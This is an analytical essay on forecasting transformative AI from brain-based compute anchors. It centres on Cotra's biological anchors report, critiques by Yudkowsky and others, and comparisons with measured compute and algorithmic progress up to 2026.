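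The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence probably required only a few "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. If n such steps must happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. People appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, assuming it has about 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, it appears this early on a fraction of about 0.8ⁿ. That fraction is 21% for seven hard steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

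This calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom explain why with an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. A lock that takes a million years to pick on average will have taken less than an hour in every case we hear about, so it looks no harder than one that takes ten hours. Even a few hard steps could therefore have required an enormous amount of luck.

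For AI, it also matters when the luck occurred. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, developers can ignore them, because computers don't need either. The timing argument suggests that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes extreme luck less likely between early nervous systems and clever animals. Neither argument rules out luck in the first nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. The total for evolution is therefore an anchor, and treating it as a ceiling requires assuming that the luck came in steps a developer can skip and that simulating an environment would not take much more computation than simulating the brains in it.

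## How well did forecasts built on the brain predict training compute?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used six estimates, including the 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolution, to predict when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI (TAI). Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, uses the term for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra had in mind a single trained model that, running in many copies, could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% to about 30% a year.

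Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. She then estimated when somebody could afford that many, as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and methods improved. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

### From a lifetime to a training run

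Cotra's simplest anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a brain does in a billion seconds at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She chose a billion seconds, or about 32 years, because she assumed that people reach peak productivity at around that age.

Cotra expected a machine to need much more computation than a person to learn. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players practise for a few years. Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts for her, and found that the human versions tended to cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to make. Cotra raised her median estimate a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10²⁷ floating-point operations.

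Cotra also adjusted the lifetime anchor to account for what companies had already done. AlphaStar, the most expensive training run of 2019, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If slightly more computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times the biological figure she started from.

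### How long does one lesson take?

Three other anchors start from the brain's computation per second instead of its lifetime total. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use F = 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs seemed less efficient than evolved ones. She estimated from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks that such a model would have about P = 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is within the usual range of estimates for the number of synapses in a human brain.

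Cotra estimated that training a network this large would take 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. She set the amount of experience in each data point equal to the effective horizon length, H, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for a language model that predicts the next word, and years for a model that spends years writing a novel and is evaluated only at the end.

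Training compute is the product of these quantities:

F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

For her medium-horizon anchor, the middle value of H is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds:

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra combined a range of values for each factor instead of multiplying single numbers, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
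|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation to age 32, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, one parameter per byte of the genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
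| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training TAI takes more compute than any anchor suggests. Cotra assumed that in that case TAI would not arrive this century. These figures come from Cotra's report. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and gives their medians as 10³² and 10³⁷.

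Cotra took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Models learn slowly under the usual training procedure, which had not improved much in decades. She thought developers might instead have to train a model to be good at learning, as evolution did with people, and evolution took about a generation to test each change.

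But she also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can often judge an action long before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's Dota program learned to win game matches of about twenty minutes with a horizon of only two minutes.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and one of her examples shows how much depends on it. Suppose a share q of the training data has a horizon of one second, the same share of the rest has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training takes 150,000 times as much computation.

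*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* later tested parts of the formula in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Training compute again rose as a power of the model's size, with a similar exponent, but the multiplier differed greatly between tasks. The exponent may not carry over to TAI. One reader summarized *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* as arguing that it could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6, where Cotra used 0.8. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the amount of data varies by nearly nineteen orders of magnitude across that range, which is more than the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors.

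### When could a developer afford it?

The second half of the forecast has nothing to do with brains. Epoch AI lists three trends that Cotra projected:

- better methods would halve the FLOP needed every two to three years
- the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold
- after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

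Cotra gave these trends much less attention than the anchors. She "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", or improvement in methods, and took her estimate mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown compared six image-recognition networks built between 2012 and 2019. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years instead, because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal such as TAI than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat.

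### The dispute over the method

In 1988, Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would match the brain and strong AI would arrive. Supercomputers reached his predicted speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky considers Cotra's later forecast a more elaborate version of the same mistake.

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of transformative AI (TAI) depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. The brain provides a single data point about the third, and it comes from evolution, which works nothing like an engineer. We don't know in detail how a brain uses its computation or how the first TAI will, and Yudkowsky thinks one unknown can't help us work out the other.

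Yudkowsky also thought the forecast was likely to be too high. As knowledge accumulates, the least computing power known to be enough to build a mind can only fall, so an estimate based on the methods of 2020 should overstate what is needed in any later year. Cotra allowed for better methods, but Yudkowsky thought her allowance absurdly small. If the computing power required halved only every two to three years, someone using 2006 techniques should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as it used. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers.

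Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI. He valued her forecast as a rough latest date for its arrival, because if training one enormous model by brute force would work by a certain year, a cleverer method could only make it arrive sooner.

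This is a better defense of the forecast's late end than of its median. Someone who expects new methods to beat brute force should expect TAI before the brute-force date, so that date should not be their best guess. Cotra's partial answer was that obstacles such as regulation could also cause delays. For that reason, she thought her model overstated the probability of TAI by early dates. She thought it understated the probability by late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. The late end isn't a strict limit either, because it assumes that brute force works. Cotra put the chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute estimate, or less, would be enough at about 80%.

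The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a seemingly complicated model depended on a few of its inputs, mainly Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. He added that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the FLOP requirement, a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and comparatively little on the trends.

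The trends matter so much because errors in them compound every year. Under Cotra's assumptions, the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold error in an anchor would move the date by only 1.8 years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that Cotra used fixed values for price and efficiency trends instead of ranges, which made her forecast look more certain than it was.

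### A forecast based only on lifetimes

Jacob Cannell, who believes that brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency, made a rival forecast in 2022. He ranked eight brains and parts of brains, along with nine artificial networks, by how capable they seemed, and argued that training compute largely explains the order. For a brain, he counted training compute as the computation it does while learning during its life, and left out evolution.

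| System | Cannell's estimate of training compute |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell extended the trend in the largest training runs to predict that AI would reach roughly human ability between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance by 2032. He accepted that this might take some new algorithms, but thought researchers had plenty of ideas and lacked the hardware to test them.

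His anchor is nearly the same as Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she weighted at only 5%. His human figure is ten times her 10²⁴, but his date is much earlier, mainly because he did not multiply that figure by a thousand to allow for worse methods.

The ranking is the weak part of the argument, because it depends on Cannell's own judgement of very different systems. He placed a network that plays Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven, though it can do nothing outside the game. Passing the compute threshold is also not enough to match human abilities. The largest Llama 3 model passed it in 2024, with nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but could not do most of what people do. Cannell's dates have held up better than Cotra's median so far, but the period he forecast runs until 2032.

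### Growth since 2020

Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. The next year, Tom Davidson published a revised model for Open Philanthropy that included the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. The model measures progress in effective compute, the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use them. If methods become ten times as efficient, one FLOP counts as ten. Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

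In 2025, John Crox compared these forecasts with measurements by Epoch AI. He found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, rather than the forecast 3.6-fold, according to Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast's error on a logarithmic scale. Methods became 3 times as efficient each year, while the forecast allowed for 1.3 times. Training compute in FLOP grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that the forecast implies. Longer training runs, which the forecasters had left out, account for much of the remaining error. Cotra and Davidson came close on prices and spending, although Cotra had considered her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken".

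Her decision to slow the trend in image recognition was only part of the problem. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, methods in her model would have improved 1.7-fold a year, still far from threefold. Alexander blames the choice of task. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Hernandez and Brown used as their standard, had become easy to match. Later research found that measured progress could differ tenfold depending on the task's difficulty, with harder tasks leaving more room for improvement.

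Other forecasters did no better on the trends. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 tournament, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. With the superforecasters' numbers, Cotra's model gave only a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. By 2023, new data on prices and spending had shown that some of the superforecasters' predictions were wrong, even though they were made two years after Cotra's and for nearer dates.

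When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its median date for TAI moved to 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because the date matches what many people in the field now expect. But this compares one forecast with others, and the model's forecast will prove accurate only if TAI arrives around then.

### Converting 2026 models to 2020 methods

Today's training runs need the same adjustment for efficiency before they can be compared with Cotra's table. Suppose a large run in 2026 took 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure that is about two and a half times what the largest Llama 3 model took in 2024.

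If the best models of 2026 took about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, they used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Over six years, that is 2.6-fold growth a year, slightly less than the 2.8-fold in Cotra's forecast. In that case, she did not underestimate the growth in computation, and the surprise came entirely from the methods.

The number of FLOP such a model would have needed with 2020 methods depends on how fast methods improved, and estimates differ. Crox used a threefold gain each year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates about fourfold, based on several kinds of evidence, with substantial uncertainty and faster gains in mathematics and coding. Ho et al. (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold.

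| Gain in efficiency per year | Gain over six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, converted to 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3-fold | 729 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| 4-fold | 4,096 | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 6-fold | 46,656 | 5 × 10³⁰ |

With threefold gains, this model would pass the median of the lifetime anchor but fall well short of every other anchor. With sixfold gains, it would reach half the median of the short-horizon anchor. It would still be far below the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, which together have 65% of the weight.

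One problem with this conversion is that the methods of 2020 might not have produced the abilities of 2026 with any amount of computation. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which takes extra computation each time they run and is not counted in training FLOP. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's review, argues that this reasoning explains much of the recent speed-up and is the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected to upset the forecast. Alexander considers it too small a change to count as a new paradigm. One reader of the reply agreed with him, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

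Cotra was right about the general approach, because long reasoning didn't replace large networks trained on large amounts of data. But gains from using more compute when a model runs are hard to express as a multiple of its training compute, and a single conversion factor hides the difference between the two uses of compute.

### Could the record have refuted the anchors?

Alexander believes that the anchors themselves came out well. He writes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the forecast would barely change if Cotra had kept only the anchor he finds most plausible, the brain-based one with a horizon of hours to days. The reply compares this with an economist who predicts modest growth for next year but allows for the Second Coming at one extreme and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. The extremes may cancel out, but they are a reason to doubt how the economist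 reached the middle forecast.

The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who gave reasons for each anchor, but the criticism of averaging is sound. Averaging several measurements of one quantity reduces random error, but Cotra's anchors are rival accounts of what training has to accomplish, and they differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. At most one or two can be nearly right, and averaging doesn't show which.

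Alexander also thinks that the record has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet TAI has not arrived. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the anchor's horizon, which is how long a model has to wait for feedback in training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which gives them feedback almost immediately, and they can still do work that takes people hours, as the short-horizon anchor would lead us to expect. The absence of TAI is also consistent with the anchor, because Cotra's median for it is 10³¹ FLOP, which a run of 10²⁶ would not reach even with the sixfold conversion.

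He is also too quick to dismiss the effect of the horizon on the date. Moving from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon one multiplies the compute requirement by ten million, which adds more than twelve years at the growth rate Cotra expected and almost seven at the rate Crox reports. Correcting the growth rate shortens the time from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor from 20 years to about 11, if each rate stays constant. Only the growth rate has been measured, but the choice of horizon has an effect of similar size.

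So far, only the lifetime anchor can be tested. Its unadjusted estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP was clearly not enough with the methods of the early 2020s, since Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, used 2.5 times as much. We can test the adjusted version by repeating Cotra's argument about what companies had already done. By December 2026, no model had made the world economy grow ten times faster. If the best models have used the equivalent of at least 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, the requirement is probably higher than that, which eliminates more than half of the anchor's probability. This changes the overall forecast little, because the anchor had a weight of only 5%.

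On these estimates, training compute has not yet reached the medians of the other anchors, so they have not been ruled out. Nobody knows the compute requirement yet, so it is too early to say that Cotra got it right, or that she got it seriously wrong, as the reply to Alexander concludes. A distribution this wide would have been compatible with almost any amount of progress since 2020, so the fact that it has not been ruled out is weak evidence that brains can be used to predict training compute.

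Cotra's dates were easier to refute. Epoch AI reports that her model put the chance of TAI arriving before 2030 at only about 8%. If TAI does arrive by then, the forecast will have done badly, mainly because of algorithmic progress, which she did not estimate from the brain. Yudkowsky had argued that the growth of knowledge was the thing nobody could graph, and the record supports him on that point. It doesn't support his stronger claim that the brain's computation is irrelevant, because a correct rate of algorithmic progress would have changed the forecast greatly even with the same anchors.

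The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, should be testable within a few years. Its median is about 6,000 times higher than the sixfold conversion and 400,000 times higher than the threefold one. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, the best models will reach that median between 2029 and 2032 if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and methods keep improving at the same sixfold or threefold rates.
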